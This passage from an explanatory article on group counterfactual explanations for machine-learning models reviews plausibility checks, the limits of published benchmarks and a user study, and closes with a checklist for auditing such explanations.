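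A classifier trained to distinguish moved inputs from real ones can detect subtler problems. The fairest comparison is with approved people whose scores are similar. Comparing moved inputs with the refused population is pointless, because the two are supposed to differ. Comparing them with all approved people can mislead, because moved inputs often lie near the boundary and the classifier may distinguish them by their scores. The analyst should round categorical features first, or the classifier will be able to identify moved inputs by their fractional values.

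The usual measure is the probability that the classifier rates a random moved input as more likely to be moved than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with 100 new inputs of each kind, chance can raise it to about 0.58. A higher value is a reason to examine the features the classifier uses. The analyst can then either exclude the impossible combinations or replace the flagged inputs with nearby real records that the model approves, and recompute the validity and both distances.

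### How far the published tests go

Most of the evidence comes from small samples of tabular data. Cao and colleagues used four datasets and Gu and colleagues used five, many of them the same. Valero-Leal and colleagues used more, but only with numerical features. They also formed their groups by clustering similar inputs, which favours a single affine map. A group of plaintiffs or refused applicants may be much more varied.

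Some measures favour a method because they include the quantity it optimises. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals. For the HELOC neural network, Discount scores 0.278 and GLOBE-CE 0.244, a 14% difference. The paper's combined score multiplies diversity by validity and divides by the transport distance, which Discount minimises. On this score, Discount gets 1.351 and GLOBE-CE 0.028, a 48-fold difference. Neither score measures whether the counterfactuals resemble real people.

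There are few outside replications. Gu and colleagues' comparison of Discount with DISCOVER is not one, because four of the five DISCOVER authors also worked on Discount.

### What people learn from group counterfactuals

Warren, Keane and colleagues tested group counterfactuals on users in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023). Warren, Delaney and colleagues followed with a conference paper, *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (2024). The idea came from focus groups with dairy farmers, who wanted to see patterns of illness across a herd.

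Their method, which does not use transport, takes five similar people and finds the two features that their individual counterfactuals change most often. It then looks for one pair of values for those features that changes the prediction for as many of the five as possible. The explanation might be that each of them would have had a predicted income above $50,000 with a bachelor's degree and a 50-hour work week.

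In the 2023 study, 207 participants predicted how a model would classify people's incomes. They practised on 40 census records, with feedback and an explanation after each, and then classified 40 new records without help. One group saw individual counterfactuals, another saw group counterfactuals, and a third also saw a hint that the person belonged to a group of similar people.

| | Individual | Group | Group with hint |
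|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new records | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Satisfaction score | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust score | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The type of explanation had no significant main effect on any of these measures. Warren and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as "modest but definite", because a separate test found that accuracy rose significantly across the individual, group, and group-with-hint conditions, in that order (p = 0.013). That test ranks the three conditions on each of the 40 records, so it does not show that the trend would hold for other participants. Average accuracy was also slightly lower with the hint than without it.

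Across all participants, accuracy rose from 79.5% during practice to 82.9% on the new records. Everyone received both feedback and explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Participants also started with high accuracy, which left little room for differences to appear.

These results provide little evidence about transport-based explanations. Participants saw one person at a time with fixed target values, whereas a transport method may produce quantile curves, a table of probabilities or a matrix. The papers that introduced collective counterfactuals, Discount, DISCOVER and the learned group maps evaluate them computationally, not with users. A useful study would include a control group that sees no explanation, and would ask participants to predict the model's decisions and to say what change would be enough for approval. Their answers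 to the second question would show whether they mistake an explanation's destination for the approval threshold.

### A checklist for a finished explanation

1. **Use of the model.** Did the method use only labels, or also scores or gradients? If only labels, return the changed features to their original values and rerun the model.
2. **Individual results.** How many people does the model approve after the move, and how many have a worse score than before? Who has to make the largest changes?
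3. **Alternatives.** Do other solutions meet the same thresholds, and which changes do they all share?
4. **Similar models.** How many of the counterfactuals remain valid under retrained models that played no part in the search?
5. **Stability.** Do the recommendations survive resampling and moderate changes in the feature weights?
6. **Plausibility.** After rounding, are the moved inputs close to real people whom the model approves?
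7. **New people.** If the explanation is a learned map, does it work for group members outside the fitted sample, or is its form too simple?
8. **Confidence limits.** Does the limit cover future applicants, or only the list that the optimiser produced?
9. **Wording.** Does the explanation claim that someone would have had these features if the world had been different? If so, ask for the causal assumptions.
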